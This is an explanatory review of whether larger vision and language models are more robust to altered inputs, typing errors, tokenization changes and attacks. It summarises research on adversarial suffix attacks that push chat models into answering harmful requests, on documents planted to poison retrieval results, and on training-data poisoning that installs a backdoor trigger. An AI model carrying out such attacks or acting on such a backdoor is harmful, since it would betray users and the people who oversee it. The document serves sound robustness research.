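Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five other possible causes: the number of training pictures, their variety, the captions, the phrases CLIP uses to classify, and the matching procedure. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures, they recovered the text originally posted with some of ImageNet's photographs. Models trained CLIP's way on those photographs and their text showed no effective robustness, so captions and matching were not enough on their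 own. They concluded that the variety of the pictures was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing. Adding more pictures of the same kind therefore mostly moves a model along the line.

How "variety" in the training data contributes to robustness is debatable. A model trained on huge numbers of sketches from the web faces little shift when tested on sketches, which may explain part of CLIP's advantage. CLIP's result is no less useful for this, since people have also seen plenty of sketches, but it is less relevant to alterations that never occur on the web, including most adversarial ones.

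### Thirty-six models and six kinds of alteration

Zimmerli and colleagues tried to measure the effects of training data and model size directly. Their models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They made changes to ImageNet pictures that included random shifts in colour and brightness, semi-transparent geometric patterns like those in CAPTCHA puzzles, and added objects. They also used existing collections of corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. For each model they calculated an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that the model got wrong after the alteration, and averaged it over six categories.

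For alterations without matching originals, they estimated the rate from the model's accuracy on similar unaltered pictures. If a model scores 80% on those and 60% on the altered ones, the estimate is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%. When they tested this method on alterations that did have matching originals, its estimates were about 3 percentage points too low on average, because models classify some pictures correctly only after alteration. The error was similar across models, so it should have little effect on the ranking.

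They then fitted straight lines to the results, using the logarithms of data and size:

| Fit | Fall in attack success per tenfold data | Fall per tenfold parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 3.16 points | |
| Parameters alone | 13.39 points | |
| Both together | 0.46 points | 12.53 points |

The data-only formula, 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(images), predicts that a model trained on 1.2 million images will fail on 36% of the pictures it classified correctly before they were altered, and that one trained on 22 billion will fail on 23%. The joint fit, which includes both data and parameter count, attributes most of that improvement to model size. Across the 36 models, ten times as much data went with about 1.6 times as many parameters. In the joint fit, 1.6 times the parameters lowers attack success by 2.7 points, so less than half a point of the 3.16-point drop for each tenfold increase in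 data is attributable to the data itself.

The joint fit appears to support the size explanation, but it controls only for the number of training images, and not for their quality, the picture resolution or the date of the design, which also tend to differ between small and large models. The joint formula predicts that Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters and 14 million training images, will fail on about 30% of pictures. It fails on 16.8%, and that difference is larger than the effect of a tenfold change in size. The best model, DINOv2-G, has a predicted failure rate of about 20% and an actual rate of 10.3%. It has 1.1 billion parameters but trained on only 142 million images, which its developers had selected carefully. The largest SigLIP models trained on 155 times as many images and came close to DINOv2-G's failure rate but did not beat it.

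The survey also doesn't measure effective robustness. Larger models tend to have higher ordinary accuracy, which could explain some or all of the 12.53 points. Excluding the pictures a model got wrong at the start doesn't remove this advantage, because a more accurate model is probably right by a wider margin on the rest. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, since the size-only formula predicts no failures at about 35 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model tested.

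The four DINOv2 models allow a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same images. They range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust. The developers trained the smaller models to imitate the largest, so the four are not quite independent. Still, this is decent evidence that size helps with alterations of this sort when the training data stay the same.

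CLIP models did worse in this survey than the amount of their training data would predict, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect the poor quality of pictures and captions from the web is the reason. This result is compatible with CLIP's place above the line, because the line is based on models of equal ordinary accuracy, while the survey compares CLIP with models trained on equally many images. A model that needs hundreds of millions of images to reach a modest ordinary accuracy can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

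Zimmerli and colleagues call all six kinds of alteration "adversarial", but most would usually be called corruptions or distribution shifts. The attacks are black-box, meaning that they use no information about the network's parameters or gradients, and they don't search for the alteration that would lower a particular model's accuracy most. A pattern laid over a fox changes the picture far more than an attack limited to 4/255 per pixel, but it is a much weaker test of the worst case. The 3.16 and 13.39 points therefore can't be compared with gains in robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues propose gradient-based attacks as the next test of the trends.

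They also showed how much a small network can gain from training on altered pictures. They trained an ordinary ResNet50 for three more rounds, with half of the pictures overlaid with a geometric pattern. They then compared it with four other models and six people on pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, using a different and harder pattern. The people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the strongest pattern, although each of them saw only 25 pictures per difficulty level. The original ResNet50 lost accuracy under even the faintest pattern. The retrained one came close to human accuracy, as did DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters.

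So 26 million parameters were enough for that alteration, and the original ResNet50 failed because of its training. In further tests, the retrained networks coped with patterns in new shapes and sizes but not in new colours. At the strongest setting, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

### Resemblance to human vision

If large networks are coming to process images more as people do, they might become robust in the same way. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 models to see whether those that resemble human or animal vision better resist adversarial attacks. The models came from Brain-Score, a public library that scores models on 106 tests. Some tests compare a model's internal activity with recordings from monkeys' brains, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure performance on distorted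 or unfamiliar pictures.

Unlike Zimmerli and colleagues, they used AutoAttack, with the change to each pixel limited to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 or 1/255. Even the largest of these is a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. They kept the limits low because a stronger attack would have brought many of the models close to zero accuracy and hidden the differences between them.

Models' average similarity to brains and people predicted their robustness poorly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy between models, and similarity to people's answers explained 7%, and only at the weakest setting. Average performance on the distorted and unfamiliar pictures explained up to 27%. At the two stronger settings, models that scored higher on individual tests of human-like behaviour were often less robust.

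The few tests that did much better all concerned texture or shape. One kind measures how well a model's activity matches brain responses to textures. Another uses images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and records whether the model labels that image "cat" or "elephant". Shape bias is the share of these labels that match the outline. Models with more shape bias tended to be more robust, but a correlation among trained models can't show that shape bias causes robustness, because something else, such as adversarial training, could produce both.

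Very large models have also made some of their clearest progress towards human vision in shape bias. When an image's shape and texture conflict, most earlier models follow the shape 20 to 30% of the time, and people do so 96% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) reported 87% for its largest model. That model was also trained on about four billion images, so the result doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data any better than other comparisons of finished models. Nor does it measure robustness to attack, since making a network attend to shape may remove one easy way to fool it and leave many others.

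A network that matches human accuracy on altered pictures may still process them differently than people do. Hoak and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which many of the best models matched or beat people on most of its sets of distorted and unfamiliar pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recommend also checking whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. If a person and a network are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of pictures and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Only agreement above that level suggests that they find the same pictures hard. Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognize objects.

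### A dispute about scale

Two commenters on an online forum argued in late 2022 about whether robustness to adversaries would improve with scale, and they disagreed largely about how to read surveys like these. One thought the question was untested because the networks that attackers had beaten were small, including a Go program that he guessed had ten million parameters. He argued that the little research on scaling suggested that size helped, and that the law of robustness implied that much larger networks might be both necessary and sufficient. He also noted that a huge literature had failed to produce defences that lasted more than a year or two, which he thought might mean that small networks are impossible to defend.

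The other replied that failed defences of small networks are no evidence that large ones would succeed. He pointed to accuracy-on-the-line plots. Under natural shifts, models trained on more data lay above the line, CLIP most clearly. Under adversarial attack, those models mostly fell below the line, and the models that did well used adversarial training or other measures designed for robustness. He concluded that natural shifts and adversarial attacks are different problems, and that there was no evidence in the data that scale alone would solve the problem of adversarial attacks.

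The first commenter's argument from failed defences is weak, because many of the defences failed for reasons unrelated to size. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a published defence in which following the gradient towards higher error made the network more accurate. He reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in its code, and accuracy fell from 92% on unaltered pictures to 5% under attack. The defence had made the gradient misleading without making the network robust, and a larger network with a misleading gradient would be no safer. Hoak and colleagues had similar trouble and had to drop seven models that imitate an early stage of the brain's visual system, because AutoAttack couldn't run properly on them. They suspect that earlier reports had overestimated the robustness of such models.

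His appeal to the law of robustness also claims too much, since the law sets only a minimum size.

The second commenter's evidence also has a gap, because his plots compared amounts of training data and he assumed that a larger model would have roughly the same effect as more data. The joint fit by Zimmerli and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, at least for milder alterations, since it attributes almost all the improvement to model size. But his main point, that ordinary training on more pictures does little against an adversary, doesn't depend on the assumption.

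Later work has partly filled the gap. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues and the billion-parameter networks of Wang and colleagues showed that size helps when training includes attacks, though usually by a few points. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, warns that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average performance as systems improve, a view close to the second commenter's. The first commenter could still answer that a billion parameters is well below Bubeck and Sellke's guess for ImageNet.

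## Experiments on language models of different sizes

Size is hard to separate from training data in surveys of image models, because different laboratories built the models in different years. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because developers often release them in families that share a design and differ mainly in size. In the best cases, the models in a family are also trained on the same text, so if the larger ones handle altered text better, neither a newer design nor more data can be the reason.

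In these families, larger language models don't reliably resist attacks unless they are trained to, though they need fewer training examples than smaller models to learn this. When the input contains ordinary noise such as typos, larger models usually lose a smaller percentage of their score than smaller ones, but often about the same number of points.

### Two families under attack

The most thorough of these experiments are in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which Nikolaus Howe and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Earlier evidence was limited. For instance, a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues found a weak link between model size and resistance to hostile prompts but tested only three sizes.

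The main model family was Pythia, ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text. Comparing them separates the effect of size from the effect of data, but not from the effect of compute, because a larger network needs more arithmetic to process the same text. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest model took about 850 times as much compute to train as the smallest. The number of training tokens per parameter also fell from about 21,000 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest.

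The second family, Qwen2.5, is more capable but provides a less controlled test of the effect of size. Its developers did not release the training text, and they put the models through several further stages of training. Howe and colleagues used the models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They estimate that the smallest was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on about 10.5 trillion.

They turned most of the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer with one that chooses between two labels, which left the Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Each model then trained on 20,000 examples of a task. There were six tasks:

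- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations with an AI assistant
- picking the more harmless of two such conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- saying which of two words is longer

Simple tasks suit this comparison because even a tiny model can do most of them. The 7.6-million-parameter model got at least 98% of the emails right. The two conversation tasks were much harder, and no model reached 75% on either. A seventh test measured whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests, as judged by another language model.

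All the attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of a text. One repeatedly tried random tokens, another used the model's gradient to find better ones, and a third searched for them without the gradient. The measure was again the attack success rate, which counts only texts that the model handled correctly before the attack.

### Size without safety training

On film reviews, size seemed to help enormously. The gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 classifiers varied less. Larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness. (The attacks were stronger on some tasks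 than on others, so the percentages are comparable only within a task.)

These disagreements suggest that fragility is not mainly caused by having too few parameters. Across the same ten networks, trained on the same text, robustness improved steeply with size on one task and not at all on another. Nearly all of the networks did well on both the spam and word-length tasks, so a general lack of ability does not explain the difference.

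Unlike the classifiers, the chat models became harder to push into answering a harmful request with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which only the chat models had received. Their later results fit that explanation, but the chat models also did a different task, and the smallest refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest.

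Results were much more regular from the attacker's side. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the compute spent on the attack, the data roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose a is 0.5. Spending 100 times as much compute then multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a 1% success rate to about 9%, and another hundredfold increase raises it to about 50%. A smaller a means that extra effort gains the attacker less. Under the gradient attack, a generally fell as Pythia models grew on four of the six tasks, but size made little difference on the password and word-length tasks. Under the search without gradients, the trend on spam ran the other way.

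To compare models fairly, the researchers expressed the attacker's compute as a fraction of the model's training compute. One millionth of the training compute is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the largest Pythia and about 10¹³ for the smallest. Each step of an attack requires running the model, so a larger model takes more compute to attack even when the attack succeeds after the same number of steps.

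### What larger models gain from adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to withstand the gradient attack. In each round they attacked 200 new texts, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved, whereas image classifiers tend to lose some accuracy on unaltered images after this kind of training.

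The larger models needed fewer training rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. The researchers planned for this by giving the 12-billion-parameter model 5 rounds and the smallest model 60. Large models that were more robust at the start remained so, but the gap did not widen.

With enough rounds, models of every size brought the attack success rate below 5%. This counts against the necessity claim, at least for this attack on a task as easy as spotting spam. A model with 7.6 million parameters, far smaller than most robust image classifiers, learned both the task and the defence, though it took longer to learn the defence.

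Model size mattered more when the attack changed after training. The researchers trained Pythia models against strings at the end of a text, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the text, no model was reliably robust, though the researchers had the resources to run that test only once. Robustness to a weaker attack transferred about equally well at every size. Training against random strings improved robustness to the gradient attack more in small models than in large ones, perhaps because the small ones had been failing for simpler reasons.

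Larger models generalized better from the same kind of training, which is the experiment's best evidence that parameters themselves help. But a person who has learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email will also ignore it at the beginning, and the models did not gain this ability with a thousandfold increase in size.

### The attacker's compute and the defender's

Attackers and defenders can both use more compute, so a defence that works today may fail against an attacker who uses more. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on a single text, and how that amount rises as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. If the two amounts are plotted on logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that each time the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must also double theirs to keep the same chance of success.

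For every model size, the slope was below 1. If it were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple its compute to make the attacker double theirs. At a fixed model size, then, increasing compute on both sides favours the attacker. But the lines for larger models were higher on the graph, meaning that the same amount of defence compute forced the attacker to use more. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

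Part of this rise occurs simply because each step takes more compute on a larger model. If a model 100 times as large needs the same number of training rounds and falls to the same number of attack steps, the defender and the attacker both use 100 times as much compute. On the small model's line, with a slope of 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The large model's line is therefore ten times higher, even though the model takes no more steps to fool. The attacker does need the extra compute, but so does the model's owner every time an ordinary user sends a text.

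The two budgets also measure different things, because the defender trains once to protect the model on every text, while the attacker must run a new attack for each text. A 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. The experiment is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting whether attackers or defenders will win. It covers one kind of defence and classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 240 times as many.

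### Typing errors

Most altered text comes from ordinary users in a hurry. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates these users' typing mistakes. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed by different hands, using the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages. It leaves numbers unchanged because a wrong digit would change the answer to an arithmetic problem.

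The experiments covered three sizes from each of three model families, tested on reading, reasoning, mathematics and translation. With about one error for every ten words, the chat version of Google's Gemma 3 lost 9.9% of its average score at 1 billion parameters, 5.7% at 4 billion and 3.7% at 12 billion. OLMo 2's loss also fell with size, from 9.5% to 4.3%. Qwen3's loss did not, and was 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% at the three sizes.

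Those percentages are shares of each model's score on clean text, which averaged about 24 points for the smallest Gemma and about 61 for the largest. Converted to points, the losses from typing errors were nearly equal, at 2.4 for the smallest Gemma and 2.3 for the largest. The smallest and largest OLMo models each lost about 1.7 points.

The larger Gemma is plainly better when measured by the share of its correct answers lost to typing errors, which indicates how far to trust a correct answer. The drop in percentage points is the better measure of how much typing errors reduce a service's accuracy. Small models may also lose fewer points because they score closer to chance on clean text. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores 25% with or without typing errors. A fairer test of size would use only the questions that both models answer correctly on clean text,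 and count how many each gets wrong when typing errors are added.

The losses also depended on the task. Errors in one of every ten words barely changed Qwen3's score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the heaviest noise lowered its score on school mathematics from about 40 to 27. Tuning the models to follow instructions raised their scores but did not make them more robust to noise.

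### Unusual tokenization

The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. A model that normally receives "time" as one token could also receive it as "ti" and "me". A reader would see no difference. The split can change when engineers revise a model's token list after training.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split prompts in 27 languages into tokens at random. On questions about a passage, Qwen3's score fell by 14.6% relative to its score with standard tokenization at 4 billion parameters, 12.0% at 8 billion and 10.8% at 14 billion. The percentage shrank because the larger models started with higher scores, while the drop in points was close to 7 at every size.

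School mathematics gives a better test of the effect of size because all three models scored between 44% and 46% on the normal version. Size helped modestly, with the loss falling from 21.1% of the normal score in the smallest model to 16.2% in the largest, or from about 9.3 points to 7.3. On two multiple-choice tests, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models also had almost equal normal scores, and the larger one lost about a point less. The 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions on those tests, so its results there don't measure robustness.

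The losses differed more between model families than between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Averaged over six tasks, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters lost 11.4%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size lost 23.8%. Ghosh and Jyothi also trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 further on differently tokenized English. Its accuracy rose by about three points on both normal and unusual tokenization, so the gap between them barely changed.

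### New names and numbers in mathematics problems

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, made five new versions of each of 248 school maths problems in nine languages. In one well-known problem of this kind, a woman eats some of the eggs her ducks lay, bakes with others and sells the rest. Someone who can solve it should still be able to if the woman's name and the number of eggs change and an extra sentence mentions the apples her uncle brings.

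Changing only the names had little effect, lowering the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 85.4% on the original problems to 84.7%. New numbers lowered it to 72.7%. Some of that drop may come from harder arithmetic, and some from memorization, since the original problems have been public for years and a model may have seen the answers. A larger model can memorize more, which would raise its score on the originals and make its drop on the new versions look larger.

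Xu and colleagues found no clear pattern with size. They report that the drop in score grew with model size for Gemma 3 and shrank for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. However, Gemma 3's drop does not appear to grow in their published scores for problems with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. It was almost the same at 4 billion parameters (16.8 points) as at 27 billion (17.0 points), and it fell from 34% to 24% of the model's original score. The older Gemma 2's drop did grow with size, both in points and as a share of its original score.

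The table shows these results alongside those for typing errors and tokenization. The points are approximate because they come from the published scores and percentages.

| Models, with parameters | Disturbance | Share of score lost, smallest to largest | Points lost | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1–12 billion | Typing errors | 9.9% to 3.7% | 2.4 to 2.3 | Smaller share, same points |
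| OLMo 2, 1–13 billion | Typing errors | 9.5% to 4.3% | 1.7 to 1.7 | Smaller share, same points |
| Qwen3, 1.7–8 billion | Typing errors | 5.7% to 5.7% | 1.7 to 2.9 | Same share, more points |
| Qwen3, 4–14 billion | Tokenization, reading | 14.6% to 10.8% | 7.0 to 7.1 | Smaller share, same points |
| Qwen3, 4–14 billion | Tokenization, mathematics | 21.1% to 16.2% | 9.3 to 7.3 | Better by both |
| Gemma 3, 4–27 billion | Changed problems | 34% to 24% | 16.8 to 17.0 | Smaller share, same points |
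| Gemma 2, 9–27 billion | Changed problems | 43% to 45% | 22.9 to 27.6 | Worse by both |
| GPT-OSS, 20–120 billion | Changed problems | 22% to 11% | 14.7 to 8.7 | Better by both |

In four of the eight rows, whether size helped depends on the measure. Size helped in two of the other four, if a constant share with a higher loss in points counts as no help. GPT-OSS improved the most, but it is the only family in the table that the researchers could not stop from reasoning before it answered in the mathematics test. They set the reasoning to its lowest level, and the larger model may have used it better.

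Training explains more of the differences than size does. Llama 3, an older model with 70 billion parameters, lost 47% of its score on the changed problems, while Gemma 3, with 4 billion, lost 34%. The loss fell from 15 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 7 for its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. Google has not published the sizes of these two models, so the improvement could have many causes.

### Search models

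Some language models turn queries and documents into lists of numbers, and a search engine then finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3 versions of these models at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, misspellings cut the quality of the smallest model's results by 17.4% and the largest's by 10.1%. Larger models were also more robust to synonyms. Size helped less, and less consistently, when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the query.

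They also planted 50 documents, written with full knowledge of the model, in a collection of millions, to see how often one would reach the top 20 results. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, this happened for 25.1% of queries with the smallest model and 11.0% with the largest. On the set of Google queries, the middle-sized model did slightly better than the largest.

One of Li and colleagues' tests bears on the law of robustness, which links fragility to steep functions. They estimated how much, on average, the layers of each search model can stretch their inputs, a rough stand-in for the model's Lipschitz constant. They found no significant link between this estimate and fragility, though one would be expected if steepness were the main cause. The test is weak, because it covered only a handful of models and an average over layers is a poor guide to the slope near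 a particular query. How tightly a model bunches its documents together was a better predictor, and models that spread them out were less disturbed by misspellings.

### Impossible and improbable events

In the experiments described so far, greater size usually helped a little or made no difference. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, describe a case where it often hurts performance. They compared pairs of sentences in which one describes an unlikely event, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", and the other an impossible one, such as the same sentence ending in "brake". A model passes if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability.

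One study tested 35 language models from ten families, none tuned for chat, on 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs of sentences, each with one possible and one impossible sentence. In the hardest pairs, the impossible sentence ended in a word related to the topic and the possible one ended in an unrelated word. No model did better than chance on these pairs, and many did worse. Smaller models often beat larger ones.

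A plausible reason is that "brake" often appears near "car", and larger models learn such associations more thoroughly. The association helps predict the next word in most text, but here it leads to the wrong answer. More capacity helps a model follow the patterns in its training text, which improves robustness only where those patterns lead to the right answer. A large model can learn to handle misspelt words because they are common on the web, but it has little text to learn from about brakes that issue parking tickets.

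The test measures the probabilities a model assigns to words, not its answer when asked whether a brake can issue a ticket. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current chat model would very probably answer that question correctly. But the result shows that increasing size alone does not necessarily correct an error inherent in the task of predicting text.

### Larger models and confident wrong answers

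*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. Larger and more heavily tuned models were right more often. But they still failed some easy questions while solving hard ones, and they more often gave a wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question.

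"Reliable" here means that a user can tell when to trust the answer, which is different from succeeding every time a task is repeated. The comparison also didn't separate the effects of size and tuning, since the newest models had more of both. A model that people have trained to be helpful may stop evading questions because of that training, whatever its size.

Later work supports the second explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give no credit for declining to answer. Alongside the paper, OpenAI published figures for two of its small models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. Its successor declined 52% and got 26% wrong, with almost the same number of right answers. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, but such a large drop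 in attempted answers, with so little change in the number of right ones, looks like a result of training. The 2024 finding is best read as describing how developers were tuning their models at the time.

### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also tamper with the text a model learns from. Larger models seemed likely to be safer from this, because they train on more text and a fixed number of bad documents makes up a smaller share of it. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues).

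In "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples", researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They hid a few documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack was unreliable with 100 of these documents but succeeded at every model size with 250.

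Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, a share about 22 times smaller than in the smallest model's. If the effect had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, and the number of bad documents still mattered more than their share.

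Over the range the experiment covered, a model with 22 times as many parameters and 22 times as much clean text was no better protected. One possible reason is that a model that needs fewer examples to learn a defence, as the larger Pythia models did, may also need fewer to learn to misbehave, which would offset the effect of the extra clean text. The experiment stopped at 13 billion parameters and used a harmless kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant something subtler in a model with a trillion parameters.

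## Single-pass and recurrent processing in vision

A person who can't make out an object in a photograph can keep looking, whereas an ordinary image classifier processes the image in one forward pass. The single-pass claim is based on this difference.

The brain's wiring seems to support the claim. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that most connections between areas in the primate visual cortex run in both directions, and that neurons within an area also form loops. A feedforward network, by contrast, passes activity only from input to output.

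Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte suggest that the brain may refine a first guess in steps. After a first pass through the visual areas, it might guess that an animal is a dog. Rival guesses then compete, and the leading one changes how earlier areas interpret the edges and textures in the picture, which may in turn change the guess. Recurrent connections can also replace many specialized units. There are too many possible outlines to store a template for each, but the brain can trace any of them by repeatedly applying a single local rule, such as "join neighbouring edges that line up". It traces the clear parts of an outline first, and these help it resolve the ambiguous parts.

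If vision works this way, an alteration that causes an error in the first sweep will fool the viewer only if the error persists through the later ones. But feedback could also reinforce the error, because a wrong first guess would bias how the brain interprets the edges. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

Unrolling converts a recurrent network that runs for a limited time into an equivalent feedforward network. It makes one copy of the network for each step and connects each copy's output to the next. A five-layer network that runs for ten steps becomes a fifty-layer network. If each layer has a million weights, the recurrent network stores 5 million. The unrolled network also stores 5 million if the copies share weights, but 50 million if every layer has its own. All three versions do the same amount of arithmetic per image.

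A recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward network, so much of the claim that single-pass processing limits classifiers becomes a claim about network size. Saying that a classifier fails because it cannot loop, or because it has too few layers, may describe the same shortage of processing steps.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but argue that it does not make recurrence unnecessary. An unrolled network may be too large to fit in a skull or a computer, and it may need more training data because it has more weights to learn. Its builder also has to choose the number of steps in advance. Suppose a system tracks a moving ball by combining each new video frame with a prediction from the frame before. The unrolled version needs a new set of layers for every frame, so it would have to be infinitely deep to process video that never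 ends.

Some uses of feedback are much easier for a feedforward network to imitate. If a person expects to see a red berry, a signal from outside the visual areas can prepare those areas to respond more strongly to red. This takes one sweep down and one sweep up, which the network can copy with a few extra layers.

The conversion doesn't always work in reverse, because a fifty-layer network can be folded into a five-layer loop only if the same operations are useful at every step. They often seem to be. Residual networks, such as ResNet50, become equivalent to recurrent networks when their layers share weights in the right pattern. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite experiments by Liao and Poggio in which residual networks trained with this restriction did about as well on standard tests as unrestricted ones, with far fewer parameters. A deep network can therefore have many more parameters than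 its task requires.

### Recurrent networks on ordinary photographs

A fair test of recurrence has to control for size, because loops add connections and therefore parameters. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues did this in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (2020). They started with a small feedforward network and made a recurrent version by connecting the units within each layer to one another. They also enlarged the original in three other ways, to give it at least as many parameters as the recurrent version. All the networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs:

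| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | 11.0 million | 58.4% |
| With larger filters | 39.8 million | 56.5% |
| With more filters per layer | 40.0 million | 60.3% |
| With more layers | 28.9 million | 62.7% |
| With recurrent connections | 28.9 million | 64.4% |

The recurrent network beat the deeper one by 1.7 points with the same number of parameters, but it also did more computation because it ran for several steps. To control for this, Spoerer and colleagues let it stop once its confidence was high enough, with most of its probability on a few classes. It stopped early on easy pictures and ran longer on hard ones. When they set the required confidence so that it used the same average computation as a feedforward network, the two had almost the same accuracy. The largest difference was 0.7 points, in favour of the small feedforward network.

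It would count against the single-pass claim if recurrence brought no gain at equal parameters and equal computation. This experiment found roughly that result for ordinary accuracy. The recurrent network's advantage was that it could keep computing after the others had to stop.

Spoerer and colleagues also built an unrolled version of their recurrent network in which every layer had its own weights. It performed the same number of steps with 212.7 million parameters instead of 28.9 million, and it was more accurate. Adding steps without adding parameters also helped.

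Twenty people looked at 96 photographs of single objects and pressed a button to say whether each was animate. The researchers compared their reaction times with the point at which each network became confident. A recurrent network trained on ecoset, a set of pictures chosen to reflect the categories people meet in daily life, predicted the reaction times best. It did better than every feedforward network, including its unrolled twin, though other people's reaction times predicted a person's times better than any network did. This is evidence that human vision is recurrent in a similar way, but the experiment did not test robustness directly, because none of the pictures had been altered.

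### Images that monkeys recognize late

Neuroscientists have often held that the brain recognizes a clearly visible object in a single forward sweep, whatever its position, size or angle. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) describes this view and adds that hidden or crowded objects probably need more than one sweep. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution* (2019), Kar, Kubilius and colleagues looked for signs of this extra processing in monkeys.

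Two monkeys and 88 people viewed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs. Some images were ordinary photographs, and others showed objects partly hidden, deformed or pasted at odd angles onto cluttered scenes. AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, did the same task. The monkeys did much better than the network on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as it on 149 "control" images.

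Electrodes at 424 sites recorded activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. For each image, the researchers found when a simple classifier could first identify the object from that activity as accurately as the monkey did. The median was 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 after a challenge image. Neurons began to respond to both kinds of image at almost exactly the same time, so the delay did not come from a slow start in the eye or the early visual areas.

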